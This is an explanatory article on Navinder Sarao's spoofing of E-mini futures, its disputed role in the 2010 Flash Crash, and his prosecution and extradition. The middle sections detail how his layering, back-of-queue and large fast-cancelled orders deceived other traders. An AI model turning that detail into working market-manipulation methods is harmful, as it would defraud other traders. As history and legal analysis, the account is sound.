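# Navinder Sarao, spoofing and the cause of the 2010 Flash Crash

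## The crash of 6 May 2010 and how it was first explained

The Flash Crash was a sudden collapse and recovery of US share prices on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large American companies, was down nearly 1,000 points, or about 9 per cent, on the day. It lost and regained most of that within about half an hour. Two federal agencies investigated the crash, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading. In September 2010 their staffs published a joint report that traced the crash to one very large sale of stock-index futures in a market already short of buyers.

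Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, does not appear in that account. In April 2015 the US government charged him with years of market manipulation, and the CFTC now said he had contributed to the crash, according to Fox Business' *CME Group Says It May Review Flash Crash Stance After Sarao Arrest*. The government accused him of spoofing, which means placing bids or offers with the intent to cancel them before anyone fills them. Whether he spoofed, whether his orders moved prices, and whether they helped cause the crash are separate questions, and good evidence on one can be poor evidence on another.

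### The E-mini and its order book

Both the 2010 account and the 2015 charges centre on the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. It trades electronically on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). One contract, or lot, is worth 50 dollars times the index, so a buyer gains 50 dollars for every point the index rises and a seller loses the same amount. The index was around 1,100 in May 2010, so a lot represented about 55,000 dollars' worth of shares. Some people trade E-minis to bet on the market, and others use them to hedge. An investor who owns a large portfolio and fears a fall can sell E-minis. If the market does fall, the gain on the futures offsets the loss on the shares.

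A trader who wants to deal at once sends a market order, which takes the best price available. A trader who is willing to wait sends a limit order, which names the worst price he will accept. If nobody will trade at that price, the order rests in the order book, the exchange's list of unfilled bids and offers. Here is a small book with invented figures:

| Price | Lots bid for | Lots offered |
|---|---|---|
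| 1,100.75 | | 900 |
| 1,100.50 | | 700 |
| 1,100.25 | | 500 |
| 1,100.00 | 500 | |
| 1,099.75 | 800 | |
| 1,099.50 | 900 | |

The best bid is 1,100.00 and the best ask is 1,100.25, one tick apart. A tick is the smallest price step the exchange allows and is worth 12.50 dollars a lot. If someone sells 1,000 lots by market order, the first 500 sell at 1,100.00 and the rest at 1,099.75, and the best bid drops by one tick. If buyers had just cancelled nine tenths of their bids, leaving 50, 80 and 90 lots, the same sale would clear all three price levels, and the remaining 780 lots would go to lower bidders, perhaps at far lower prices. Liquidity is the amount that people can buy or sell at once without moving the price much, and there is very little of it in the second case.

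Traders also watch the order book imbalance, which is the difference or ratio between the lots offered and the lots bid for. In the invented book the imbalance is slight, at 2,100 against 2,200. Many more offers than bids would suggest that the price was about to fall.

In the real market, the public could see the total size of the orders at each of ten price levels on either side, but not who had placed them (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, *The Flash Crash*, 2017). Traders could change or cancel a resting order any time before someone traded against it.

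### The afternoon

Traders were on edge from the morning. In his statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton (2010) attributed this largely to "the worsening economic news coming out of Europe", where a debt crisis had broken out in Greece. Most of the times below come from *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report by the agencies' staffs released on 30 September 2010 and listed on the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page. The time at which the large seller finished comes from the agencies' preliminary findings in May, as covered in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. All times are in Chicago's Central Time, one hour behind New York.

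| Central Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Morning | Prices slide; volume and volatility run high |
| 1:32 | A mutual fund group starts a program to sell 75,000 E-minis |
| About 1:41 | The fall steepens |
| 1:45:28 | Bids for fewer than 1,050 lots remain in the E-mini book; CME's safeguard halts trading for five seconds |
| 1:45:33 | Trading resumes and the E-mini turns upward |
| 1:40 to 2:00 | Some single shares and funds trade at absurd prices |
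| 1:51 | The mutual fund group stops selling |
| 2:08 | The E-mini is back near its level before the drop |

CME calls its safeguard Stop Logic. Many traders leave stop orders, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a given level, and one such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. When a chain of these orders would move the E-mini's price by more than 6 index points (24 ticks), the exchange's computers pause trading. Traders can still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then sets the reopening price.

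Terrence Duffy (2010), CME's executive chairman, testified to the US Senate two weeks after the crash that just before the halt the E-mini fell 12.75 points, or 51 ticks, in about half a second on sales of some 1,100 lots. In the invented order book above, a sale of nearly the same size moved the price by one tick. After the five-second halt, the market reopened three ticks higher and rose more than 40 points in three minutes, according to a 2011 speech published by CME Group.

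The worst prices in individual shares came while the futures were already recovering. Between 1:40 and 2:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and exchange-traded funds took place at prices 60 per cent or more away from their 1:40 levels. Some shares traded at a cent and others at 100,000 dollars. These prices were stub quotes, which market makers post far from the market price when they must quote but do not want to trade. Once genuine bids had gone, a small investor's order to sell "at the market" could be filled at a stub quote. The E-mini lost only about 3 per cent over the session, although its high was about 10 per cent above its low.

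### The account of September 2010

The staff report begins its explanation with thin liquidity and a large sell order. It does not name the seller, describing it only as "a large fundamental trader", meaning one that trades to change a lasting position. PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* (2010) says an unnamed source told the Associated Press that the seller was Waddell & Reed, a fund manager in Kansas. The seller wanted to hedge shares it owned. It sold 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about 4.1 billion dollars, which produced the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position since the start of the year.

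In this account, the way the firm sold matters as much as the amount. It used a program that set its pace at 9 per cent of the volume traded over the previous minute, without regard to price or time. If 100,000 lots had traded in that minute, the program would sell 9,000, even if none of the buyers meant to keep the contracts. On 6 May the firm sold 75,000 lots in about twenty minutes. The staffs noted that on an earlier occasion it had taken more than five hours to sell its first 75,000.

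At first, the buyers included long-term investors, arbitrageurs and high-frequency traders. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, bought E-minis and immediately sold the same exposure elsewhere, either as individual shares or as SPY, an exchange-traded fund that holds the S&P 500. Their sales spread the selling pressure from futures to shares. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second and hold positions only briefly, soon began to sell the E-minis they had bought.

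With few other buyers in the market, the high-frequency traders sold largely to one another. The CFTC and SEC staffs called this a "hot potato" effect. They counted more than 27,000 contracts traded by these firms in the fourteen seconds up to 1:45:27, during which the firms' combined holdings grew by only about 200. Waddell & Reed's program set its pace by volume alone, so it sold faster as this trading sped up, even though the volume was not a sign of liquidity. Meanwhile other buyers withdrew, and by 1:45:28 the bids left in the E-mini amounted to less than 1 per cent of those at the start of the day. In the share markets, sharp price moves had automatically paused many firms' trading systems. Some firms then stayed out, which left stub quotes as the only prices available for some orders.

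The program had sold about 35,000 lots by 1:45. It sold the other 40,000 or so in the next six minutes, much faster than before, while the price was rising. This fits awkwardly with the simple account in which one giant order caused the crash. Selling at that pace was evidently not enough to push the E-mini down once buyers had returned, so the explanation depends heavily on why they had left, which a nervous market explains only loosely.

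Kyle and Obizhaeva (2012), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, studied five crashes using a theory that predicts how far a sale should move a price, given the market's trading activity and volatility. The 2010 fall was larger than the theory predicts for a sell order of that size. They suggest that fast selling deepens the temporary part of a price drop, which agrees with the staffs' emphasis on the program's speed but does not rule out other contributing causes.

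### What the high-frequency traders did

The staffs took part of their E-mini narrative from an early version of a study by Kirilenko, Kyle, Mehrdad Samadi and Tugkan Tuzun, all of whom had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors. The *Journal of Finance* published the final version in 2017. The four had a record of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including the accounts on both sides, and they sorted more than 15,000 accounts by behaviour. Intermediaries were accounts that bought and sold all day while holding little. They classed the sixteen busiest intermediaries as High Frequency Traders and the others, nearly two hundred, as Market Makers. They based both classes on the three days before the crash, so that an account's behaviour on 6 May could not affect its label.

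The sixteen accounts traded about a third of all volume on the earlier days and 29 per cent on 6 May, but together they never held more than roughly 4,000 lots. The Market Makers never held more than 1,500. The sale was for 75,000 lots, far more than the two groups' largest holdings combined. Between 1:32 and the halt, long-term sellers sold nearly 34,000 lots more than long-term buyers bought, and a mixed class of accounts that probably included the arbitrageurs bought most of the excess.

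Kirilenko and colleagues then tested whether the intermediaries traded differently as prices fell. On ordinary days, a one-tick rise within a given second coincided with net buying of about 32 lots by the High Frequency Traders and net selling of about 14 lots by the Market Makers. High Frequency Traders therefore tended to trade with price moves, while Market Makers traded against them. During the fall, the Market Makers' pattern changed markedly. The High Frequency Traders' pattern showed no significant change, but the test used about 800 seconds of data and could have missed a modest one.

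The sixteen accounts ordinarily sold into falling prices, so this result does little to clear them, although people have sometimes read it that way. Shortly before the halt they sold about 2,000 lots while the price dropped sharply. The study also shows that in calm conditions they made money by buying from slower traders who had not yet withdrawn their offers, just before the price rose. From 3 to 5 May they did 34 per cent of all buying against resting offers, but 58 per cent of it in the last 100 lots before the best ask rose. Firms that trade this way add a lot of volume but very little capacity to hold positions for other traders. The study makes no causal claim from its regressions, because prices and holdings affect each other.

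### The broken link between markets

According to the staff report, arbitrage spread the fall from futures to shares. Menkveld and Yueshen argue in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* that the trouble came when arbitrage stopped. Normally a large seller of E-minis reaches buyers in every related market, because arbitrageurs buy from the seller in one market and sell in another. If they drop out, the seller reaches only the buyers in the E-mini market, and the same order moves the price much further. Both accounts can be true if arbitrage continued in the early minutes and stopped near the end.

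When arbitrage works, the same asset has almost the same price everywhere. Menkveld (2017), in *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash*, reports that quotes drifted abnormally far apart across trading venues seconds before the plunge, both for the E-mini and SPY and for the 31 shares that crashed hardest. The price of the manufacturer 3M on the BATS exchange moved away from its price on other exchanges just before the steep drop. Yueshen adds in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that the shares whose price links across venues failed first were also the first to crash.

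A gap between quotes that opens seconds before a plunge may have caused it, but whatever drove buyers away could also have caused both. The two economists call their own evidence "suggestive".

Menkveld and Yueshen also had the large seller's own trades. Half of its sell orders were limit orders and half were market orders, which contradicts the argument by analysts at the data firm Nanex that the seller only waited for buyers to accept its limit orders. During the rebound, when the seller's program was selling fastest, the E-mini lagged behind SPY. When the gap was widest, traders could buy the E-mini for over 1 per cent less than others were bidding for SPY, but hardly anyone did so to profit from the difference. Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that trading in a market cut off from others lost the seller between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or roughly 2 to 6 per cent of the whole order.

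### The exchange objects

The day after the report was published, CME, which ran the market where the report said the crash began, rejected the claim that the large order was to blame. CME Group (2010) called the sales genuine hedging by a manager with a 75-billion-dollar portfolio, and the way they were entered "legitimate and consistent with market practices". The 75,000 lots made up 1.3 per cent of the day's volume of 5.7 million, and less than 9 per cent of the volume while they were being sold. CME added that sentiment had clearly turned before the selling began.

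The point about sentiment is fair, and the staffs had made it too. The percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because a day's volume is a poor comparison for a sale made in twenty minutes, and much of the volume in those minutes came from intermediaries trading contracts among themselves. The order was far larger than what intermediaries were prepared to hold, which was never more than 6,000 lots by Kirilenko and colleagues' figures.

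When news of Sarao's arrest broke in April 2015, CME Group (2015) repeated that its own analysis had found that the futures market did not cause the crash, and claimed that regulators had reached the same conclusion. The claim about regulators is hard to reconcile with the staff report, whose account of the crash begins with a sale of futures.

There was little debate in 2010 about whether deliberate manipulation had played a part. Paul Zubulake, an analyst at the research firm Aite Group, concluded from the report that "there was no market manipulation", as quoted in WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. The trade records behind part of the official narrative could not have settled the question. Kirilenko and colleagues worked from completed trades and, as they point out, did not observe orders that never executed. An offer cancelled before anyone takes it does not appear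 in such data, however large it was and however many traders saw it.

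## How Sarao's false orders worked

Sarao entered tens of thousands of orders that he meant to cancel before anyone filled them. The charges concern these orders, which he entered alongside his genuine ones. He traded E-minis through his own company, where he was the only employee. On most days he bought and sold tens of thousands of lots, held each position briefly and ended the day with none. The fullest description of the false orders is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016), which settled the CFTC's case against him and whose findings he admitted.

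### How a spoof is meant to pay

A spoofer uses false orders to get a better price on genuine ones. In the example in the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016), Sarao first sold short, meaning he sold lots he did not hold and would have to buy back. He then placed false sell orders to push the price down and bought the lots back for less.

The invented order book in the previous section had offers for 2,100 lots, bids for 2,200, and a best bid of 1,100.00. Suppose a spoofer sells 100 lots short at that price and then offers 600 lots at each of four prices from 1,101.00 to 1,101.75. The offers now total 4,500 lots, more than twice the bids. Other traders cannot tell that one person placed more than half of them. If they conclude that the price is about to fall, some will sell and others will lower their bids, which pushes the price down. If the best ask drops two ticks, to 1,099.75,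 the spoofer can buy back his 100 lots there, make one tick on each (1,250 dollars in all), and cancel the 2,400 lots he never meant to sell.

A spoofer can also profit when the price recovers. According to the CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015), Sarao typically sold and bought back at lower prices while his false orders were in the book. After withdrawing them, he bought and then sold as the price rose again.

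The false orders could work only if other market participants reacted to them. The government assumed that many traders and automated programs compare the bids and offers in the order book and trade on the difference. The court accepted this in the consent order as a finding both sides had agreed to, without testing it at trial. The assumption is plausible because genuine offers carry information about supply, but *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) found little or no link between imbalances deep in the book and later price moves.

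A spoofer risks having someone accept his false offers. If the price rose and buyers took all 2,400 lots in the example, he would hold a short position that lost 30,000 dollars with every further tick up. He could reduce this risk by offering at prices far above the market, but other traders have less reason to worry about offers that are unlikely to be filled.

### The emails to programmers

Much of what Sarao wrote to programmers in 2009 is about this danger, and the Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2015) quotes the emails at length. On 26 January he told a programmer that an early version of his software was running, and that they now had to make it work "in terms of me moving the market like we discussed". A week later he said that when he was short he wanted to "spoof it down". On 24 February he asked for an easy way to vary the size of his orders, because others would notice if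 he kept using the same sizes, "rendering my spoofing pointless". On 27 February he complained that he was "getting hit on my spoofs all the time", meaning that other traders were filling them, and that it was costing him a lot of money, and he was still complaining in May.

In June he asked the company that supplied his trading software for a "cancel if close" function, which would withdraw an order when the market came near it, and for a way to enter several orders at different prices with one click. He also wanted the software to cancel an order if too few other orders stood between it and the market, or as soon as a small part of it traded. If 2 lots of a 500-lot order traded, the software was to cancel the other 498. By November he had a version that he could switch on and off, and that kept offers three, four, five and six prices away from the best offer.

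An honest trader might want some of these functions, such as to withdraw an offer when the market turned against him. The February emails are much harder to explain innocently, because a trader who wants to sell has no reason to complain when someone buys. The first charges, from the CFTC and in the FBI agent Gregory LaBerta's *Criminal Complaint* (2015), quoted only emails from June 2009 onwards. The franker February emails appeared in the indictment in September 2015.

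Sarao's explanations changed over time. In 2010 he told Eurex, a German exchange, that he entered and deleted every order by hand and that his orders were "100% at risk, 100% of the time". In 2014 he told Britain's Financial Conduct Authority that he "rarely" placed orders that moved with the market, although he had by then switched on his layering program more than 3,600 times. Fortune (2016) reported that, after his arrest, he said he had spoofed to throw off high-frequency traders who were trying to profit from his trades. That may have been part of his motive, but it fits poorly with an email about "moving the market", and he admitted in the plea agreement that he had meant to shift prices.

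### Four ways to avoid being filled

The consent order describes two automated techniques and two manual ones.

The Dynamic Layering Program placed four to six large sell orders, each one tick above the last, with the lowest usually at least three or four ticks above the best ask. When the best ask moved, the program moved all of the orders with it, on average within half a second. To fill these orders, buyers would have had to clear several price levels before the program moved them. The program usually stayed on for about seven minutes, and the E-mini fell by slightly more than one tick on average while it ran. Sarao's genuine selling at those times may have caused some of that fall.

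On twelve days that the CFTC studied closely, Sarao cancelled more than 99 per cent of his layered orders without trading any part of them. Other traders also cancelled almost half of their orders of similar size without trading any part. Sarao's layered orders averaged 504 lots, compared with 7 for other traders' orders. He modified each one 161 times on average, while other traders modified theirs less than once on average.

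On a sample of days in April and May 2010, offers in the order book exceeded bids by about 500 lots on average when Sarao's program was off and by 3,000 when it was on, according to analysts whom LaBerta consulted. The increase is about the size of Sarao's own orders, so these figures measure how much he changed the appearance of the book but not how other traders responded.

The "Back-of-Queue" program let him place orders much nearer the market, often at the best bid or ask. CME fills orders at the same price in order of arrival, and a trader who enlarges an order loses his place in the queue. Suppose Sarao was offering 400 lots at the best ask and another trader then offered 50 at the same price. The program would raise Sarao's order to 401 lots, moving it behind the other trader's 50. Buyers therefore had to take everyone else's offers at that price before they reached his. He used the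 program from January 2012 to October 2013. Prosecutors said he had paid a software company about $24,000 for it, and he later testified that the contract reflected his wish not to be "hit" on certain orders, according to Perkins Coie's *Bellwether Spoofing Case Goes to Trial in Chicago*.

Sarao relied on speed when he used 2,000-lot orders, the largest CME allowed in the E-mini. He placed each one by hand at the best bid or ask, traded a much smaller genuine order on the other side, averaging about 186 lots, and usually cancelled the large order within two seconds. On 3 March 2014 he bid for 2,000 lots at 1,839.25 and almost immediately offered 169 lots one tick higher. He sold 20 of them and cancelled the bid, all in little more than a second. About three seconds later he entered the same bid again, sold the remaining 149 lots within a millisecond, and cancelled the bid half a second after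 that. He did not need the price to move to profit. Selling the 169 lots at the best ask instead of one tick lower was worth about 2,100 dollars, and the whole episode took less than five seconds.

His other manual orders were mostly for 188 or 289 lots. The consent order calls them "Resting Spoof Orders", though he typically cancelled them within two seconds. He usually placed them two or three ticks above the best ask, often several at a time. On the CFTC's twelve days, he entered nearly 80 per cent of them while the layering program was running. On 5 May 2010 he entered 107 in just over an hour, on top of 2,500 layered lots, and cancelled all but four before anyone traded against them.

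The figures below come from the consent order, except those for the 188- and 289-lot orders, which come from the CFTC complaint and cover only the twelve days. The last column compares Sarao's profit per genuine lot while using the technique with the profit on his other trades.

| Technique | False orders | Usual size | Share filled | Profit (dollars) | Profit per lot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layering | 19,888 | about 2,000 lots in a block | 90 orders, at least in part | 9,667,258 | at least 1.7 times |
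| Back of the queue | 2,136 | 795 lots across about two orders | 3.5% of lots | 1,319,792 | at least 3.2 times |
| 2,000-lot orders | about 800 | 2,000 lots | 2.1% of orders, 0.4% of lots | 1,884,538 | more than 16 times |
| 188- and 289-lot orders | 1,728 | 188 or 289 lots | about 5% of orders, at least in part | no separate figure | no separate figure |

Sarao's profit per lot was by far the highest when he used the 2,000-lot orders, which he placed right at the market. This is what one would expect if nearby orders influence other traders more than distant ones. But he chose when to use each technique, so market conditions could explain part of the difference.

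In his plea agreement, Sarao admitted an unlawful gain of at least $12,871,587, the sum of the three profit figures. That is about a third of the roughly $40 million he made from E-minis between 2010 and 2014.

### Twelve minutes on 4 May 2010

Two days before the crash, shortly after 11:00:36, the E-mini's best ask was 1,172.50. Sarao's program offered 600 lots at each of four prices from 1,173.25 to 1,174.00, three to six ticks above the best ask. Together the orders represented more than $140 million worth of shares.

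If the best ask fell one tick, to 1,172.25, the program lowered all four orders by one tick, putting the lowest at 1,173.00. It raised them when the best ask rose. It modified each order 152 times, about once every five seconds, and the market price drifted down over the period. At 11:12:38 Sarao cancelled all four orders without selling any lots through them.

He ran 31 such cycles that day, with the program on for a total of three hours and twenty minutes. They involved 141 orders for 83,900 lots. Meanwhile he bought 65,015 lots and sold the same number, which made him the fifth-largest E-mini trader of the day. His profit on these trades was 876,823 dollars, or about 6.74 dollars for each lot he bought or sold, which is roughly half a tick. The University of Illinois site farmdoc daily calculated that his profit averaged about a tick or less per lot on most of the days in the charges.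 He therefore needed enormous volume to make large sums.

### His orders on the day of the crash

On 6 May he used layering and the 188- and 289-lot orders, and he used both heavily.

| Central Time | What Sarao did |
|---|---|
| 9:20 to 9:26 | Layers four orders totalling 2,100 lots, then cancels them |
| 11:17 | Layers five orders of 600 lots each, 3,000 in all |
| 12:33 | Begins adding 188- and 289-lot sell orders |
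| 1:13 | Adds a sixth layered order, for a total of 3,600 lots |
| 1:40:12 | Cancels all the layered orders |
| About 1:45 | Places the last of 135 orders of 188 or 289 lots |

The cycle that began at 11:17 lasted two hours and 22 minutes, against the usual seven minutes or so, and the program replaced or modified the orders more than 19,000 times. The orders made up between 20 and 29 per cent of all the sell orders in the book and represented between about 170 million and just over 200 million dollars' worth of shares. By the time he cancelled them, buyers had withdrawn so many bids that his 3,600 lots nearly equalled all the bids that remained. During the cycle he also made real trades totalling 62,077 lots.

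Between 12:33 and 1:45, Sarao entered 135 sell orders of 188 or 289 lots and cancelled 132 before anyone traded against them. The 135 orders totalled 32,046 lots, but if he cancelled them as quickly as he usually did, other traders saw fewer than that at any one moment.

The government's accounts differ slightly on whether anyone bought from his layered orders that day. According to LaBerta and the indictment, no one did, but the court found in the consent order that 81 lots had traded. Even 81 lots is small compared with orders that stood at 3,600. According to the indictment, he made a net profit of $879,018 on all his E-mini trading that day, only about $2,000 more than on 4 May.

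Sarao cancelled the layered orders at 1:40:12, about a minute before the decline steepened and more than five minutes before CME's trading halt at 1:45:28. The orders overlapped with the first eight minutes of the mutual fund group's selling, which began at 1:32. When the CFTC (2015) announced its charges, it said he had been layering for over two hours "immediately prior to" the sharp drop.

He kept placing the 188- and 289-lot orders until about 1:45, as prices plunged. The government did not publish how many of the 135 orders came after 1:40. He probably also used the layering program again after 1:40. The court found that it ran for more than four hours and 25 minutes that day, but only four hours and 20 minutes passed between his first use of it at 9:20 and the cancellation at 1:40. The government gave no times for any later use, and none of its accounts places layered orders in the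 book during the plunge.

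## The law against spoofing and the case from charge to sentence

US law did not ban spoofing by name until 16 July 2011, fourteen months after the Flash Crash. Congress had passed the ban in July 2010 as section 747 of the Dodd-Frank Act, its overhaul of financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. The provision, now 7 U.S.C. 6c(a)(5)(C), covers futures exchanges and defines spoofing as bidding or offering with the "intent to cancel the bid or ...". Prosecutors could use it against Sarao's later trading, but they had to rely on older laws against fraud and price manipulation for his orders on 6 May 2010.

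### Intent and ordinary cancellation

Traders cancel most of the orders they place. In his ruling on Sarao's extradition from Britain, *The Government of the United States of America v Navinder Singh Sarao*, District Judge Purdy (2016) put the share on CME at perhaps 99 per cent. A law against cancelling would outlaw ordinary trading, so spoofing depends on what the trader intends when he enters the order.

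Whether an offer is spoofing depends on what the trader intends when he enters it. A trader who offers 500 lots because he wants to sell them does nothing wrong if he withdraws the offer when good news arrives. The same offer is spoofing if he enters it to frighten buyers and plans all along to withdraw it, even though it would look identical in the order book. Lord Justice Gross (2016), in *Sarao v The Government of the United States of America*, made the same distinction when Sarao tried to appeal against Purdy's ruling. Gross added that it didn't matter that other traders might have filled some of Sarao's offers before he could cancel them.

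The offence does not require the price to move either. The only spoofing count against Sarao concerns 10 March 2014, when he layered five sell orders of 300 lots each. According to the Department of Justice's indictment, the E-mini's best ask was 1,869.25 when he entered them and its market price was 1,870.75 when he cancelled them 86 minutes later, a rise of about six ticks. Prosecutors still alleged that the orders put downward pressure on the price, but they did not need to prove it for that count.

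An order book doesn't show a trader's intent, so prosecutors usually have to infer it. Brent Wible, a Department of Justice prosecutor, explained in an affidavit for the extradition case that a judge or jury should consider the state of the market and the defendant's trading patterns. Sarao's emails about his "spoofs" made his intent much easier to infer. Prosecutors also had evidence that he knew about the ban. He had received notice of it in October 2010, and in May 2013 his broker sent him a summary of new CFTC guidance. He replied that if he switched on his computer he would "see the same people breaking all those rules".

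### The vagueness objection

Many traders complained that the definition could catch legitimate orders. Michael Coscia, the first trader convicted under the provision, took that complaint to the federal appeals court in Chicago, which heard his case the day after Sarao pleaded guilty. He was appealing his convictions for spoofing and commodities fraud and his 36-month sentence (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, *United States v. Coscia*, 2017). He argued that the statute gave traders too little warning of what it prohibited, that the CFTC had not issued a regulation to clarify it, and that the definition encouraged arbitrary enforcement.

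The three judges rejected all of this. Judge Kenneth Ripple wrote that the statute "clearly defines the term spoofing" and that Coscia's conduct fell well within the core of the ban, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *7th Circuit upholds anti-spoofing conviction*. The court also gave some guidance on conditional orders, which many honest traders set to cancel if, say, the price of a related asset changes. Davis Polk, in *Spoofing Rule Governing Commodities Trading Survives Constitutional Vagueness Challenge*, reads the opinion as protecting such orders because the trader wants them filled unless the condition arises.

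Sarao's "cancel if close" function was also conditional, but it cancelled an order when the market came close to filling it. It is hard to see why a trader who wanted the trade would have used it.

Coscia's conduct was a clear case of spoofing, so the ruling settles less about traders with mixed motives, such as one who places a large order partly for show but would accept a fill. Coscia also asked the Supreme Court whether orders that other traders could fill, and sometimes did, can amount to fraud solely because of the intent of the trader who placed them. The court declined to hear the case on 14 May 2018, according to SCOTUSblog's *Coscia v. United States*. This left the appeal court's decision in place but did not endorse it.

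Enforcement continues, and penalties vary widely. In May 2026 Sidney Lebental, a New York trader, agreed to pay $200,000 and stop trading futures for a month to settle CFTC spoofing allegations involving US Treasury futures, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Trader to Pay CFTC $200,000 Over Alleged Spoofing* (2026). He neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The next month Mingran Wang, the alleged founder of Greenroots Capital Management, pleaded guilty over a scheme involving more than 3,000 instances of spoofing. He agreed to forfeit more than $1.3 million, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reports, and could go to prison for five years, according to Appel's *Hedge fund founder faces five years in prison* (2026).

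Wang traded American Depositary Receipts, which are US-traded certificates for foreign shares. The ban on spoofing in futures does not cover them, so prosecutors charged him with securities fraud. They had also relied on other charges for Sarao's 2010 orders, which he placed before the ban took effect.

### Warnings, a tip and a sealed complaint

CME contacted Sarao in March 2009, more than a year before the crash, about orders he entered and cancelled before the market opened, which seemed to shift the expected opening price. In March 2010 it told his broker that his orders had produced 1,613 error messages in five minutes, and the broker warned him that deleting orders on that scale was "not allowed". Sarao apologised and said he had been showing a friend what "the high frequency geeks" did all day.

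CME followed up on the pre-opening orders with a letter, coincidentally dated 6 May 2010, reminding Sarao that traders must enter such orders in good faith. Later that month he told his broker that he had telephoned the exchange and "told em to kiss my ass", according to LaBerta's affidavit. CME knew who was entering and deleting the orders, but none of this shows that it had recognised the layering as manipulation.

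An anonymous trader's tip led to the case. While studying order data from the day of the crash, he noticed large sell orders that moved with the price, and he took his analysis to the CFTC. By May 2014 the CFTC was questioning Sarao through the British regulator. The first charges came nearly five years after the crash. Some of the delay may be because the trade records behind part of the 2010 account left out cancelled orders.

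LaBerta swore the criminal complaint on 11 February 2015, and it stayed under seal while the US prepared its extradition request. The CFTC filed its civil case on 17 April, and police in London arrested Sarao four days later. A judge granted bail if Sarao provided a security of about five million pounds, but he did not meet the conditions and remained in custody until the court eased them in August.

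The complaint contains a section headed "SARAO's Manipulative Activity Contributed to the Flash Crash". LaBerta argued that the CFTC and SEC had identified an imbalance between offers and bids as one cause of the crash, and that Sarao had added to the imbalance. LaBerta also reported that the E-mini fell by 361 basis points, or 3.61 per cent, during the long layering cycle that ended at 1:40, but that figure is the whole fall, whatever its cause. He did not estimate how the market would have moved that afternoon without Sarao's orders.

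### Twenty-two counts

A grand jury indicted Sarao on 2 September 2015.

| Charge | Counts | Conduct | Maximum per count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wire fraud | 1 | January 2009 to April 2014 | 20 years |
| Commodities fraud | 10 | Ten separate days | 25 years |
| Manipulation or attempted manipulation | 10 | The same ten days | 10 years |
| Spoofing | 1 | 10 March 2014 | 10 years |

The maximum sentences add up to the 380 years that newspapers often quoted. Four of the ten days were in 2010, five in 2011 and one in 2014. The crash day accounted for one count of commodities fraud and one of manipulation. Two of the 2011 days, 29 July and 4 August, came after the spoofing ban took effect, but prosecutors used the ban only for the 2014 day. By then, Sarao had read the CFTC's guidance.

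The charges required different proof. Spoofing depends on intent alone. For completed manipulation, the government must also show that the defendant could influence prices, that an artificial price existed and that he caused it, a test the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois applied in the civil case. For attempted manipulation, intent and some act towards carrying it out are enough. Fraud requires a scheme to deceive people out of money or property.

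None of the 22 counts required proof that Sarao had helped cause the crash. Prosecutors still included this allegation in the facts supporting the wire fraud count, in almost the same words as LaBerta's complaint, and repeated those facts in the other counts.

### Extradition

Before Britain could send Sarao to the US, Purdy had to decide whether the alleged conduct would also have been a crime in England, with a possible sentence of at least twelve months. This test is called dual criminality. England had no offence named spoofing, so the US relied on the Fraud Act, which covers dishonest false representations, and on two financial services laws against creating misleading impressions of a market.

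Sarao's lawyers argued that his orders made no false representation, because anyone could accept them while they stood. In a market where traders cancel 99 per cent of orders, they said, nobody treats an order as a promise to leave it in place. They also pointed out that nobody was known to have been prosecuted in the UK under either of the financial services laws, but Purdy considered this irrelevant.

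Purdy ruled against Sarao on 23 March 2016, and the Home Secretary ordered his extradition in May. In October the High Court refused him permission to appeal. Gross accepted that traders cancel orders for many good reasons, but held that anyone who places an offer implies that he intends it, at that moment, to be open for acceptance. That implied statement can be false even though he is free to change his mind later. This answers the argument from the cancellation rate, which measures how often traders withdraw their orders, not what they intended when they placed them.

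Sarao also argued that any trial should be in England. He was a British citizen who had never visited the US and had done all his trading from London. His lawyers asked the High Court to disregard the crash, arguing that he had neither caused it nor materially contributed to it. The court found that most of the alleged harm was to traders in the US and to the integrity of an American exchange, and that extradition was not contrary to the interests of justice.

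Purdy found that the causes of the crash "cannot on any view be laid wholly or mostly" at Sarao's door, which leaves open a smaller contribution. He noted that 6 May was one of more than 400 days on which the prosecution relied. His finding carries limited weight because he was deciding whether to allow extradition and stressed that only a trial court could determine guilt. He had heard a defence expert on the causes of the crash, but no court had yet tested the two sides' market analysis. In the High Court, according to Gross's summary, the US lawyers maintained that Sarao had been spoofing on 6 May "whether or not he caused or contributed to the flash crash".

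### The plea and the civil order

Sarao arrived in the US on 7 November 2016 and pleaded guilty in Chicago two days later to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*. Prosecutors agreed to drop the other twenty counts after sentencing, including the two that specifically concerned 6 May 2010.

The Department of Justice's plea agreement is ambiguous about the crash. Its statement of facts describes Sarao's trading on 6 May, when he switched on the layering program about 14 times and placed about 85 layered orders, but does not mention the crash. However, Sarao also admitted the facts alleged in the two counts to which he pleaded guilty, and the wire fraud count included the passage on his contribution to the crash. He therefore admitted that contribution by reference, although the plea bargain did not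 depend on it.

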